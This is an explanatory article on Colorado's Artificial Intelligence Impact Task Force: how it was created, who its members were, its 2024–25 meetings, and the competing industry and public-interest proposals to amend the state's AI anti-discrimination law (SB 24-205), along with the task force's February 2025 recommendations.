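# Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force and its recommendations

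## Why the task force was created, who sat on it and how it worked

The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force was a 26-member advisory body that Colorado's legislature, the General Assembly, set up in 2024. It met six times between August 2024 and January 2025, mostly to hear industry and public interest groups argue over Senate Bill 24-205, the state's new law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. It produced one short document, *Report and Recommendations* (2025), which sorted proposed changes to that law by how close the two sides were to agreement and recommended further talks. The legislature replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect.

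### The law in dispute

Senate Bill 24-205 (the 2024 act) put duties on developers, the companies that build or substantially modify an AI system, and on deployers, the companies that use one, such as an employer that screens job applicants with software. Most of the duties applied only to "high-risk" systems, which the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines as systems that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one. A decision is consequential if it has a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident gets any of the following, or on its cost or terms: education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

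The definition of "substantial factor" determined how much software the law covered. A factor was substantial if it assisted in making a consequential decision, could alter the outcome, and was generated by an AI system. A program that scores résumés is therefore high-risk, because its score helps a recruiter choose whom to interview and could cost an applicant the interview, whether or not the recruiter follows it. Legislators excluded systems meant for narrow procedural tasks. They also excluded ordinary tools such as spreadsheets, calculators and spam filters, unless one of them became a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

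The act's central requirement was that developers and deployers use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people because of their race, age, sex, disability or another protected trait. A company that met the act's more specific requirements and any rules the attorney general issued was presumed to have used reasonable care, though this presumption could be rebutted.

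Developers mainly had to document their systems for deployers by summarizing the training data, describing known limitations and explaining how they had tested for discrimination. They also had to warn the attorney general and known deployers within 90 days of learning that a system had caused, or had probably caused, algorithmic discrimination. Deployers had to run a risk management program and complete impact assessments, which were written reviews of a system's purpose, data, performance and discrimination risks. These assessments were due at least once a year and within 90 days of any intentional and substantial modification.

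Deployers had to tell consumers before a decision that a high-risk system would play a part in it. If the decision went against a consumer, the deployer had to give the principal reasons, including how far the system contributed and what data it processed. The deployer also had to offer a chance to correct wrong personal data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees could be exempt from the requirements for a risk management program, an impact assessment and a public statement about their systems. To qualify, they could not train the system on their own data, had to use it as the developer intended, and had to give consumers any comparable impact assessment that the developer supplied. They still had to meet the duty of care and give consumers the required notices.

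Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so individuals could not sue under it. Companies had an affirmative defense if they found and fixed a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review while following a recognized risk management framework. For the first year, Rodriguez's original bill would have given companies 60 days to fix a violation before the state could sue, if the authorities thought a fix was possible. It also included duties for general-purpose AI models and for labeling synthetic content. Legislators dropped all of these provisions before passage and set 1 February 2026 as the start date.

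### The governor signs and promises changes

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic Senate majority leader, wrote the bill while Connecticut state senator James Maroney wrote a matching one. Connecticut's governor then announced that he would veto Maroney's version, which left Colorado to go first on its own. TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that Governor Jared Polis's administration was among those urging Rodriguez to turn his bill into a task force. Rodriguez went ahead with the bill anyway. The state's executive branch was divided over it, as the attorney general's office had testified that it contained too few guardrails.

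Polis, a Democrat and former technology entrepreneur, signed the act on 17 May 2024 and attached a statement to the legislature explaining his reservations. His main legal objection, as quoted in Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*, was that anti-discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, whereas this one was "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". He was objecting to the word "impact" in the definition of algorithmic discrimination, and he asked legislators to reexamine the idea before 2026. He also objected to what he called a "complex compliance regime" with, as Pluribus News quoted him, "narrow exceptions for small deployers". He would have preferred Congress to act because a patchwork of state rules could dampen innovation and competition, he wrote in a passage carried by Denver7's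 *Colorado Gov. Polis signs AI bill, several others into law*. If Congress did not act, he wanted stakeholders to fine-tune the law before it took effect.

Business pressure did not let up after the signing. Some 200 business leaders wrote to the governor about the act, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor, attorney general vow to revise recently-enacted AI law* (2024). On 13 June Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez answered with a joint statement promising to revise it. They named five areas of work:

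- narrowing the definition of AI systems to the most high-risk ones;
- focusing regulation on developers and less on the smaller companies that use AI inside third-party software;
- moving from proactive disclosure to traditional enforcement, in which the attorney general investigates after the fact;
- "making clear" that the consumer's right of appeal meant an appeal to the attorney general;
- finding other ways to make the state welcoming to innovation while preventing discrimination.

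The fourth item went beyond clarifying the act. The act required the deployer to offer the appeal, with a human reviewer where feasible, and a complaint to the attorney general is a different remedy. Rodriguez's signature mattered most here because it committed the act's author to reopening the law. The legislature would not sit again until January 2025, and The Colorado Sun (2024) judged a special session highly unlikely, which left about half a year for talks.

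### From facial recognition to AI

The three officials described their revision effort as a supplement to the work of a legislative task force. A 2022 law had created that body as the 15-member Task Force for the Consideration of Facial Recognition Services, to study how state and local government used the technology. In October 2023 its members recommended expanding its scope to AI and biometric technology, both inside and outside government. House Bill 24-1468, introduced on 29 April 2024, would have made that change, increased the membership to 17 and renamed the body the Biometric Technology and Artificial Intelligence Policy Task Force.

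The bill passed its first committee by a 6–5 vote. Colorado Politics' *Colorado legislation to expand size, scope of facial recognition task force narrowly passes* reports that Anaya Robinson of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado, a member of the existing task force, thought that covering all uses of AI would distract it from government surveillance. Committee members complained that the list of seats left people out. One wanted an expert in racial bias, another a consumer advocate, and a third someone from the security industry.

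On 6 May, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Revised Fiscal Note* (2024) still described a biometric and AI panel with a few changed seats. The Senate amended the bill on 7 and 8 May, the last two days of the session, replacing that panel with the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force. Its 26 seats included places close to all three of those requests. LegiScan's *CO HB1468* (2024) records the Senate vote as 28–6 and the House's final vote as 40–21, both on 8 May, the same day the 2024 act cleared the legislature. Polis signed the task force bill on 6 June, a week before the joint statement.

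The legislature created the task force through a bill separate from the 2024 act, though press accounts have muddled its origins. The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado’s lingering AI law challenges* (2025) describes the task force as a working group that Polis appointed and the June 2024 statement as the letter convening it, while Colorado Politics traced it to the 2024 act. The confusion is understandable because Polis did convene his own working group in October 2025, with 19 voting members and no legislators or lobbyists. The Gazette notes that only five of the task force's 26 members served on that group.

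### Seats and members

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1468* describes each task force seat and specifies who fills it. The Senate president and the House speaker each filled seven seats, Governor Jared Polis filled six, and the minority leaders of the two chambers filled two each. The attorney general and the state's chief information officer held the last two, in person or through a designee. Because the governor appoints the chief information officer, Polis directly or indirectly influenced seven seats.

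Nine seats went to business and technology, counting the technology experts from health care, security and finance. Six went to advocates for workers, consumers, civil liberties, people with disabilities and people harmed by algorithms. The other eleven went to four legislators, the two state officials, three academic or technical experts, and one advocate each for education and law enforcement. Five of the governor's six seats were for business or industry, while the speaker's were mostly for advocates and academics.

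For the first year, the Senate president chose the chair and the speaker chose the vice chair. They picked two sponsors of the 2024 act, Rodriguez as chair and Representative Brianna Titone as vice chair. Titone, a Democrat from Arvada, had also carried the task force bill. Senator Mark Baisley and Representative Ron Weinberg were the two Republican legislators on the task force. In August 2024, Axios' *Colorado's AI bill in national spotlight* (2024) reported that Rodriguez had defended the law at a conference of state legislators while agreeing to explore changes.

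The governor's appointees, listed in Kiowa County Press' *Latest Colorado Boards and Commissions Appointments announced*, included Loren Furman, head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, and Luke Swanson of Ibotta, a Denver company whose chief executive was a public critic of the act. Brittany Morris Saunders represented small business. Vivek Krishnamurthy held the seat for an organization representing people who have experienced algorithmic discrimination. Speaker Julie McCluskie's appointment letter (McCluskie, 2024) named Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit; Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports; Henry Claypool for disability advocates; Jon Nordmark of the software company Iterate.ai for developers; and Margot Kaminski, a University of Colorado professor. Robinson, who had opposed the original expansion, represented the ACLU. Ruthie Barko of TechNet,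 a technology trade group, and Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy nonprofit, also served.

### The charge

The legislature gave the task force a broad purpose: to consider issues and propose recommendations on protecting consumers and workers from AI systems and automated decision systems. (The governor's appointment notice put it differently, speaking of minimizing bias "while balancing innovation".) Members were to address ten issues:

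1. definitions of key terms, and which systems state law or policy should cover;
2. notice, explanation and disclosure requirements for developers and deployers;
3. ways to protect disproportionately affected communities and workers from algorithmic discrimination;
4. a code of conduct or best practices for judging the ethical and equitable impact of AI;
5. quantitative benchmarks for measuring algorithmic discrimination;
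6. how agencies, companies and outside auditors can monitor for discrimination and verify companies' claims;
7. best practices for collecting and sharing the data such checks need;
8. how the state can obtain the expertise to govern AI;
9. how to secure more and better commitments from developers and deployers;
10. facial recognition and biometric technology.

As written, the charge set out a research program, and some of it, such as the benchmarks, would have been demanding technical work. It does not mention Senate Bill 24-205, nor does it mention enforcement, a right to cure or exemptions for small companies, which all became points of contention. The June statement and the choice of chairs shifted the task force toward the narrower job of amending one law. When the lawyer Mark Champoux presented the industry groups' amendments in December, his slides, *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux,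 2024), opened with the June statement.

The task force could only make recommendations. It had to hold at least five meetings open to remote participation, then report to the legislature's Joint Technology Committee and the governor's office by 1 February 2025. The bill contains no rule for adopting recommendations. Members who were not legislators served unpaid.

### Six meetings

Appointments were due by the end of July, but McCluskie's letter is dated 3 August. The task force still held its first meeting by the statutory deadline of 1 September. The calendar below is based on the task force's report, with speakers' names taken from the agendas.

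| Date | Business |
|---|---|
| 29 August 2024 | Charge, procedures and future meetings |
| 16 September 2024 | Kaminski on legal and technical definitions of AI; Rice on the 2024 act and other state legislation; Meghan Pensyl of BSA, a software trade group, on AI regulation |
| 21 October 2024 | Business panels: TechNet, Amazon, Salesforce, Google, Iterate.ai, soona, Range Ventures, Ibotta, Microsoft and IBM. Public interest panel: the ACLU, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University |
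| 13 November 2024 | State government panel: the information technology office, the economic and trade office, and the attorney general's office |
| 20 December 2024 | Colorado Technology Association, Colorado Chamber of Commerce and TechNet; then Scherer and Gedye for public interest and consumer groups |
| 31 January 2025 | Members' discussion of recommendations |

The task force's fullest session was in October. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Agenda* (2024) for that day set aside 130 minutes for business speakers and 75 minutes for the public interest panel, on which it also listed Gedye. Six of the 14 scheduled speakers were task force members, so much of the hearing consisted of members presenting their positions to one another. By December the format was closer to a negotiation. The task force's *Agenda* (2024) for 20 December gave each side an hour to present, followed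 by 90 minutes of discussion, and both sides filed marked-up versions of the act.

That left one meeting, on Friday 31 January, to discuss what to recommend. The statutory deadline was the next day, and Privacy Daily's *Colo. AI Task Force Seeks More Time on Thorny Issues* (2025) dates the report's release to Monday 3 February.

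## What industry and public interest groups asked for

By the hearing of 20 December 2024, industry and public interest groups had both drafted amendments to the 2024 act. The Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce combined their requests in *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), a 17-page markup of the act with reasons beside each change. They found the act vague and costly to comply with. A coalition of thirteen labor, consumer, civil rights and privacy organizations filed a letter, slides and its own markup. It thought companies could evade the act too easily.

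### The trade groups' redraft

The act treated "unlawful differential treatment or impact" as algorithmic discrimination. The trade groups called this phrase potentially vague and wanted algorithmic discrimination to mean a violation of existing state or federal anti-discrimination law. They argued that discrimination should have the same meaning in all the laws a company must follow. The act left unclear whether it could penalize a disparity that no other statute prohibits, and their wording would have established that it could not. The change would also have partly addressed Polis's objection about intent, because the act would have covered unintentional discrimination only where existing law already did.

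The redraft also narrowed the list of consequential decisions, because companies could not tell from the act whether it applied to them. In employment, only decisions on hiring, promotion, termination or pay would count. Housing would cover only the purchase or rental of a primary residence, and education only admission or enrollment. Under the act as passed, it was unclear whether an employer that used software to assign shifts was deciding on an "employment opportunity", but the redraft probably would not have covered that use.

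In September, according to TSS Colorado's *Business leaders plead for changes in state's new AI law*, Meghan Pensyl of the software trade group BSA had pointed out that the act's definition of a developer covered companies that built any AI system, high-risk or not. The trade groups proposed adding the words "high-risk" to the definition. They also proposed excluding more systems from the high-risk category, including those that perform a preparatory task for an assessment and "other internal business operations tools".

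They had not settled on a new test for "substantial factor". Simon Morrison of Amazon told the task force that the existing test covered decisions in which AI played a role but not a major one. In December, Champoux still listed the definition among the proposals under review, along with exceptions for small businesses.

Developers' main request was to delete the words "reasonably foreseeable" from the duty of care, so that it would cover only the known risks of a system's intended and contracted uses. They argued that a developer should not have to predict what its customers will do with a product. Pensyl worried in particular about customers that alter a system after the developer has advised against it. The proposal's weakness is that a developer who tests little will know of few risks, and the duty would cover only those.

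The trade groups also wanted to make the act's presumption of reasonable care conclusive, so that the attorney general could no longer rebut it. They would have let the attorney general write rules to implement the act but not to add requirements. They argued that an open-ended power to add requirements could violate Colorado's nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much lawmaking power legislators may hand to the executive.

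Businesses criticized the consumer's right to appeal more than any other clause. TechNet (2024) called it "untenable" in its October presentation and had previously asked legislators to remove it. Ruthie Barko of TechNet and Adam Burrows of Range Ventures, a Colorado venture capital fund, objected to the labor required to handle every appeal. Seth Sternberg, who runs the Boulder company Honor Technology, noted that an employer that rejects an applicant without using AI does not have to offer an appeal or explain how it trained its managers.

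The redraft replaced the appeal with a report to the attorney general, whose office would look for patterns by company, industry or system when deciding what to investigate. The idea has some merit, because a single rejected applicant can rarely see such a pattern, but it would have done little for that applicant. Under the new clause, she would have received notice that an AI system was a substantial factor, the system's name and instructions for reporting a concern. She would have lost the statement of principal reasons and the chance to correct wrong data, although the trade groups' explanation covered only the appeal.

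The trade groups also wanted enforcement to start with the attorney general instead of the company. The act required a deployer that discovered algorithmic discrimination to notify the attorney general within 90 days. The groups proposed ending this self-reporting, which they thought might be "legally problematic" in some circumstances. Companies would keep their documentation, but the attorney general could demand it only with reasonable cause to suspect a violation. The groups also wanted companies to be able to withhold "confidential or proprietary information" as well as trade secrets, because they thought the state's definition of a trade secret left some sensitive material unprotected. A company that withheld something would have to say so and explain why.

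The trade groups wanted the attorney general to describe the violation and the remedy before suing, then give the company 90 days to comply. They argued that a new law should encourage compliance and not punish companies that act in good faith but miss a technical requirement. They presented this right to cure as a restoration, but it went further than the one in Rodriguez's original bill because it was longer, permanent and automatic.

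The trade groups also asked for a year's delay, to 1 February 2027. Some of the exemptions they proposed would have mattered more in the long run. One would have excluded every creditor subject to the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers nearly all lenders. That would have removed most lending decisions from a law written partly to regulate them. The groups argued that financial models already face federal oversight and testing for bias.

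Several of these requests had official backing. In their June statement, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had proposed appeals to the attorney general and after-the-fact enforcement. They had also written that they "remain open to delays", in a passage that TechNet put on its slides.

### Start-ups and other business critics

Smaller companies described the act as a threat to their existence. Burrows said he would have to advise companies developing and using AI to move their headquarters out of Colorado. Jon Nordmark of Iterate.ai wanted legislators to raise the 50-employee threshold, but the trade groups had not yet taken a position on that change. Luke Swanson, the technology chief of Ibotta, called the act "an innovation tax". Ibotta had 850 employees, so a higher threshold would not necessarily have helped it.

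Swanson and Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology disagreed in October over whether the act applied to Ibotta's digital discounts. Scherer thought it clearly did not. Swanson replied that people who missed an offer could accuse the company of discriminating against them in financial matters. Their disagreement is better evidence that the act is vague than the warnings about relocation, which were predictions by people with an interest in the outcome. TSS Colorado also cites a survey by the employment law firm Littler in which 73% of executives reported cutting back on AI in human resources because of regulatory uncertainty, but that finding concerned regulation in general, not Colorado's act.

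Rodriguez called the presumption of reasonable care "a get-out-of-jail-free card" and asked why companies still found the act too burdensome.

Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, made the most far-reaching business proposal in *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205* (2025), a letter it filed for the December 2024 hearing but misdated by a year. The group wanted legislators to stop regulating AI as a technology. It argued that existing civil rights law already applied to algorithms and that legislators could close any gaps with rules for particular sectors. It also argued that stricter rules for software alone would give companies a reason to discriminate offline. At a minimum, it asked for a delay.

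### The coalition's case

The public interest groups started instead from the problem that people often do not know when a company has used AI to judge them. Scherer told the task force that "we on the outside would have no idea what is going on" unless the law forced companies to disclose it. He and Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports presented the coalition's slides, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, in December.

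The coalition argued that companies have reasons to keep quiet about automated decisions: the decisions are unpopular, disclosure invites regulators to look, and the tools may not work. If a company concludes that the law does not cover its software, it will disclose nothing, and nobody outside will learn enough to challenge that conclusion. The groups therefore put a broad definition of covered systems first among the provisions they wanted to keep. In Colorado Public Radio's *As Colorado refines its law on AI discrimination*, Gedye said the law should cover any system that could influence the outcome.

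In their letter, the Consumer Federation of America (2024) and 12 other groups also defended consumer notices, impact assessments, the right to reasons and a human appeal, and the attorney general's rulemaking power, most of which the trade groups wanted to cut back. The signatories then asked for changes of their own.

The coalition of advocacy groups wanted legislators to prohibit the sale or use of discriminatory systems outright. EPIC's *Advocacy groups call on Colorado lawmakers to strengthen the state's AI Act* (2024) contrasts this ban with the act's duty of care, under which a company that had taken reasonable care would not be liable. The coalition argued that American civil rights law generally prohibits discrimination however careful the company was, and that the Supreme Court had held 50 years earlier that discrimination did not require intent. The Court's holding applies to employment,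 but it does require intent for claims under the Constitution's equal protection clause. The coalition also argued that a laxer standard for software would be perverse because one biased system can violate the rights of thousands of people.

Notices under the act had to describe a system in plain language, which the groups thought a company could do without telling anyone how it would reach a decision. Their markup listed what a notice should contain:

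- the personal characteristics the system measures, and how it measures them;
- why those characteristics are relevant to the decision;
- what humans contribute, and how they use the automated output;
- a link to the system's logic, main parameters, data sources and latest impact assessment results.

The coalition argued that vendors already gave most of this information to prospective clients, and that people with disabilities especially needed it in advance. It also wanted companies to explain, after a decision, what the person could have done to get a different result, as Minnesota's privacy law requires for profiling. It said a company that could not explain a decision this way should not use the system. This last demand would rule out some complex models even if they were accurate and fair.

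The groups wanted impact assessments to examine whether a system measured what it was supposed to. They also wanted companies to check for barriers to disabled or pregnant people, deceptive trade practices, labor law violations and intrusions on privacy. A worker can lose an opportunity because of a false record, even without discrimination.

The coalition objected most to exemptions that left a judgment to the company. For instance, a deployer could refuse an appeal if it was "not in the best interest of the consumer", and the coalition saw no reason why the company should decide that for the consumer. It also considered the 50-employee threshold far higher than those in other civil rights and labor laws, and wanted no exemption for a small company that used AI on large numbers of people.

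Finally, the coalition asked for a private right of action. The act classed violations as unfair trade practices but withheld the right to sue that consumers usually have over such practices. The groups also wanted local district attorneys to be able to enforce the law, as Rodriguez's original bill had allowed. They pointed to state privacy laws, which they argued had little effect because enforcement was weak.

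The coalition used "right to cure" to mean the act's existing defense for companies that fixed their own violations. It wanted to limit that defense to inadvertent violations that affected fewer than 100 consumers and that reasonable diligence could not have uncovered. The trade groups asked for a separate 90-day cure period in addition to the defense.

### One hiring decision under both drafts

Suppose that an employer's software scores job applicants and a manager, who sees the scores, makes the final choice.

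| | 2024 act | Trade groups | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover the software? | Yes, since the score can alter the outcome | Disputable: the employer could call scoring a preparatory task | Yes |
| Notice before the decision | The system's purpose and a plain-language description | As in the act | Also the traits it measures, their relevance to the job and how the manager uses the score |
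| Rights after a rejection | Reasons, correction of data, appeal with human review where feasible | Notice that AI was a substantial factor, and a way to report concerns to the attorney general | The act's rights, plus advice on what could change the result |
| Liability for unlawful bias | If the employer failed to use reasonable care | None under the duty of care if the employer met the specific requirements | Regardless of care |
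| Who can sue under the act | Attorney general | Attorney general, after 90 days to cure | Attorney general, district attorneys and the applicant |

Now suppose the software has wrongly marked down 150 applicants over the age of 50. Under the trade groups' draft, the attorney general would tell the employer what to fix, and the employer could avoid a lawsuit by fixing it in time. Under the coalition's draft, fixing the error would not be a defense, because it affected more than 100 people. Whichever draft prevailed, any of the 150 could also sue the employer under existing employment discrimination law, but they would first have to suspect that the software was at fault.

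### The evidence from New York City

The coalition called New York City's hiring law "a cautionary tale". Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish it and notify applicants. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. In practice, employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test. An employer could avoid the law by treating a tool's score as one factor among several.

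*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students posed as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). The coalition told the task force that companies had "almost totally ignored" the law.

The study cannot support that claim because the researchers did not know how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. An employer with nothing on its website might have had no such tool, judged its tool out of scope, notified applicants by email, or broken the law. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this uncertainty and warned against treating it as non-compliance. The researchers were also not entirely independent of the coalition, since Consumer Reports' *New Research* lists the organization as a partner in the work.

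Their findings on employer discretion are more useful to the coalition. Two employers could use an identical model and have different duties, depending on how much weight each claimed to give the score, and no outsider could check those claims. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8; a ratio below that is conventionally grounds for suspecting discrimination. The researchers thought employer discretion might explain this result too, because an employer with a worse ratio could choose not to publish it.

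A New York State Comptroller audit published a year after the hearing gave firmer evidence about enforcement. It covered the city's record from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that city officials found one problem among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same group. The Comptroller explained in a newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the city had particular difficulty when employers did not disclose their use of AI. The law firm DLA Piper warned companies in *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) that earlier city reviews might have missed deficiencies in their bias audits.

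The Comptroller's findings support the coalition's concerns about hidden use and weak enforcement more than its concerns about definitions. New York relied on complaints to enforce its law and gave applicants no right to sue under it, so its experience cannot show how a narrow definition would work with a stronger regulator. Colorado's definition was also much broader to begin with. The coalition warned against a proposal to cover only systems that were a "controlling factor" in a decision. The trade groups did not include that proposal in their December draft, but their exclusion for preparatory tasks would have given employers much the same discretion.

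### Compromises that either side could reopen

The coalition reminded the task force that labor and consumer groups had also opposed the original bill, and that many of the clauses industry disliked were already compromises. If legislators reopened those clauses, the groups would push for changes in the opposite direction from industry. They would propose broader definitions from a California law and a Texas bill. The Texas wording would cover any output that a company meant to consider in a decision, alone or with other criteria.

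The public interest coalition's main example was trade secrets. An early version of the bill had let companies withhold anything they considered "confidential or proprietary", which the coalition refused to accept. The compromise protected only trade secrets and required companies to tell consumers when they withheld something on that ground. When the trade groups asked for the old phrase back, the coalition threatened to seek the removal of the whole exemption.

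Titone, one of the act's sponsors, also described it as a compromise. She told Colorado Public Radio that its backers had known of ways to add accountability but had to balance them against opposition from technology companies.

The argument over secrecy continued at the task force's final hearing, in January, where critics of disclosure brought up foreign adversaries and the progress of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. According to Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing*, public interest groups replied that disclosure was meant to check whether companies complied with the law, not to give their secrets to competitors.

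## What the February 2025 report recommended and what it left unresolved

The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force made one general recommendation in its report, which was that policymakers and stakeholders should keep talking "in the coming weeks and months" and agree on changes to the 2024 act where they could. It did not say who should convene these talks or when they should end. In the rest of its advice, which fills less than three pages, the task force sorted the proposed changes into four categories by how likely industry and public interest groups were to agree on them.

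### The four categories

| Category | Issues listed | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent consensus | None named | Adopt the changes unless others raise strong objections |
| Consensus achievable with more time | Definition of consequential decisions; exemptions for systems, developers and deployers; information that developers give deployers; timing and triggers of impact assessments | Draft wording together |
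| Consensus dependent on linked changes | Definition of algorithmic discrimination; definition of "intentional and substantial modification"; information that companies give the attorney general; deployers' risk management programs | Look for compromises across several sections of the act |
| Firm disagreement | Definition of substantial factor; duty of care; small business exemption; right to cure; trade secret exemptions; consumer's right to appeal; scope of the attorney general's rulemaking and possibly the act's start date | No substantive recommendation |

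The task force wrote that "a handful of relatively minor proposed changes" had apparent consensus, but it did not name any of them. Legislators could not have followed its advice to adopt them without asking members what they were. In the law firm Baker Donelson's *The Colorado AI Act Shuffle* (2025), Matt White and Alex Koskey listed clearer definitions and lighter documentation requirements as changes with universal support. But the task force had put developers' documentation under "achievable" and spread the disputed definitions across the three categories without apparent consensus.

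On the "achievable" issues, members accepted that the concerns were valid but disagreed about how to fix them. For example, they wanted a clearer definition of consequential decisions that would still cover AI uses that significantly affect consumers and workers. Members could share that aim but disagree about whether the law should cover software that assigns shifts.

The two sides firmly disagreed about how, or whether, to amend some provisions. The task force hoped for "creative solutions" to these disputes but did not suggest any, so it gave legislators no advice on the definition of "substantial factor" or on the duty of care.

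The lists contain only examples, so an issue missing from them may still have been unsettled among members. For instance, no category includes the coalition's request for a private right of action.

### How some disputes depended on others

The task force thought four issues might require a broader bargain. It described each link between issues in only one sentence, but the text of the 2024 act helps show how the links worked.

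Impact assessments are the simplest case. The act required one every year and another within 90 days of any "intentional and substantial modification", meaning a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. An employer that updated its résumé-scoring software would have to decide whether the update counted. The trade groups wanted to count only changes that materially increased a known risk, and to limit assessments to one a year. If legislators set fixed intervals, updates would no longer trigger assessments, so the two sides would have less reason to fight over the definition. However, an employer that changed its software a month after an annual assessment could then wait 11 months to assess the change, instead of three.

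The task force overstated the point when it suggested that fixed intervals might make the definition of a modification irrelevant, because the Colorado General Assembly had also used the term to define a developer. An employer that retrained purchased software would still need to know whether it had become a developer and taken on a developer's duty of care. Developers also had to update their public statements within 90 days of such a modification.

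The definition of algorithmic discrimination depended on the duty of care, because the duty determined what a company had to do about the outcomes that the definition counted as harm. Under a duty of care, a careful company would not be liable, so it could more easily tolerate a broad definition. Under the outright ban that the coalition wanted, companies would have a much stronger reason to insist that the definition go no further than existing anti-discrimination law. The public interest groups could more easily accept a narrower definition if the obligation were strict.

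Neither side could judge how much it would give up by conceding on the definition until it knew what the obligation would be and who would enforce it. But the task force had placed the duty of care, one of the hardest issues, under "firm disagreement". Settling the definition, supposedly the easier issue, might therefore depend on settling the duty of care first.

The third link was between what companies told the attorney general and what they told consumers. If the trade groups succeeded in ending self-reporting and restricting demands for documents, the attorney general would have to rely more on complaints, and people can complain about a system only if they know a company used it. It would therefore have been safer for the public interest groups to give up some reporting to the state if consumers kept their notices and their right to reasons. If legislators weakened both kinds of disclosure,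 a biased system could go unnoticed outside the company.

Finally, the task force suggested considering deployers' risk management programs together with their impact assessments, two requirements that overlapped. A program set out the people and procedures a deployer used to find and reduce discrimination risks, and it could cover several systems. In an assessment, the deployer looked for the same risks in one system or a comparable set of systems. The Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce wanted the law to presume that systems conforming to a recognized risk management framework met the program requirement. If legislators agreed, the assessments would matter more as evidence of how a deployer had handled a specific system.

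The task force missed at least two other links between issues. The presumption of reasonable care depended partly on the attorney general's rules, so the scope of rulemaking affected how demanding the duty of care would be, but the report lists rulemaking and the duty of care as separate disagreements. The trade secret exemption let developers withhold some of the documentation they owed to deployers, so an agreement on documentation would have been incomplete without one on trade secrets. Yet the report puts documentation under "achievable" and trade secrets under "firm disagreement".

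### The draft and the final hearing

The Colorado AI Impact Task Force's *Final Recommendations* (2025), a draft dated 30 January, the day before the last meeting, listed six "achievable" items and five under "firm disagreement". The final report lists four and seven. Two items moved from "achievable" to "firm disagreement", and none moved the other way. One was the trade secret exemptions, and the other combined the scope of the attorney general's rulemaking with the possible change to the act's timing. On both, the task force went from asking the two sides to draft a fix to making no substantive recommendation.

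Members also made smaller changes. They replaced the draft's reference to "crafting" exemptions with a call to rework the existing lists to address the concerns of both industry and public interest groups. They also added advice that legislators consult the attorney general's office before changing what companies must report to it. The two versions are otherwise almost identical, and neither names any consensus changes.

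Byte Back published an account of the meeting on 31 January. Members first briefly debated the definitions of "consequential decision" and "substantial factor", which some wanted to broaden and others to narrow. The discussion of small businesses was more heated. Some members wanted to extend the small-business exemption to developers, which the 2024 act did not do, while others warned that this could undermine accountability. One member proposed replacing the exemption with tiers, so that no company would be exempt from the law but certain requirements would depend on company size.

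Titone, the vice chair, thought legislators should look at a company's impact instead of its size. Her example was Pied Piper, a start-up with few employees and millions of users in the television comedy *Silicon Valley*. The coalition had made much the same argument in December. Neither Titone's approach nor the proposal for tiers appears in the final report, which keeps the draft's question of whether to "retain, minimize, or expand" the exemption.

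Leading members also said they did not expect the task force to agree on trade secrets or disclosure requirements. This is consistent with the decision to move trade secrets to "firm disagreement", but Byte Back does not connect the two, and it mentions no discussion of the scope of rulemaking or the act's start date. Disagreement at the hearing cannot have been the only criterion for moving an item, since members also argued about consequential decisions and the timing of impact assessments, and both stayed under "achievable". The report says only that the task force discussed recommendations that day, and neither it nor Byte Back explains why the items moved.

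Rodriguez assured members that discussions would continue and that legislators would eventually amend the act.

### The wider charge

In House Bill 24-1468, the Colorado General Assembly required a report on the task force's findings and policy recommendations on ten issues. The February 2025 report is much narrower and lists disputes about one law, the 2024 act. It touches on key definitions, disclosure and protection from algorithmic discrimination, but only through proposed amendments to that act.

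The report does not propose any benchmarks for measuring bias, although legislators had reserved a seat on the task force for an expert in the quantitative evaluation of AI systems. Benchmarks might have helped with the dispute over algorithmic discrimination, since the act required deployers to assess the risk of discrimination without specifying how large a disparity should cause concern. The report also contains no code of conduct and no advice on how outside auditors could verify companies' claims or how the state could obtain AI expertise.

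The report also does not mention facial recognition, the subject the legislature created the original task force to consider in 2022. Judging by the report's list, none of the six meetings had a session devoted to it. The report bears out Anaya Robinson's warning that a broader remit would distract the group from government surveillance.

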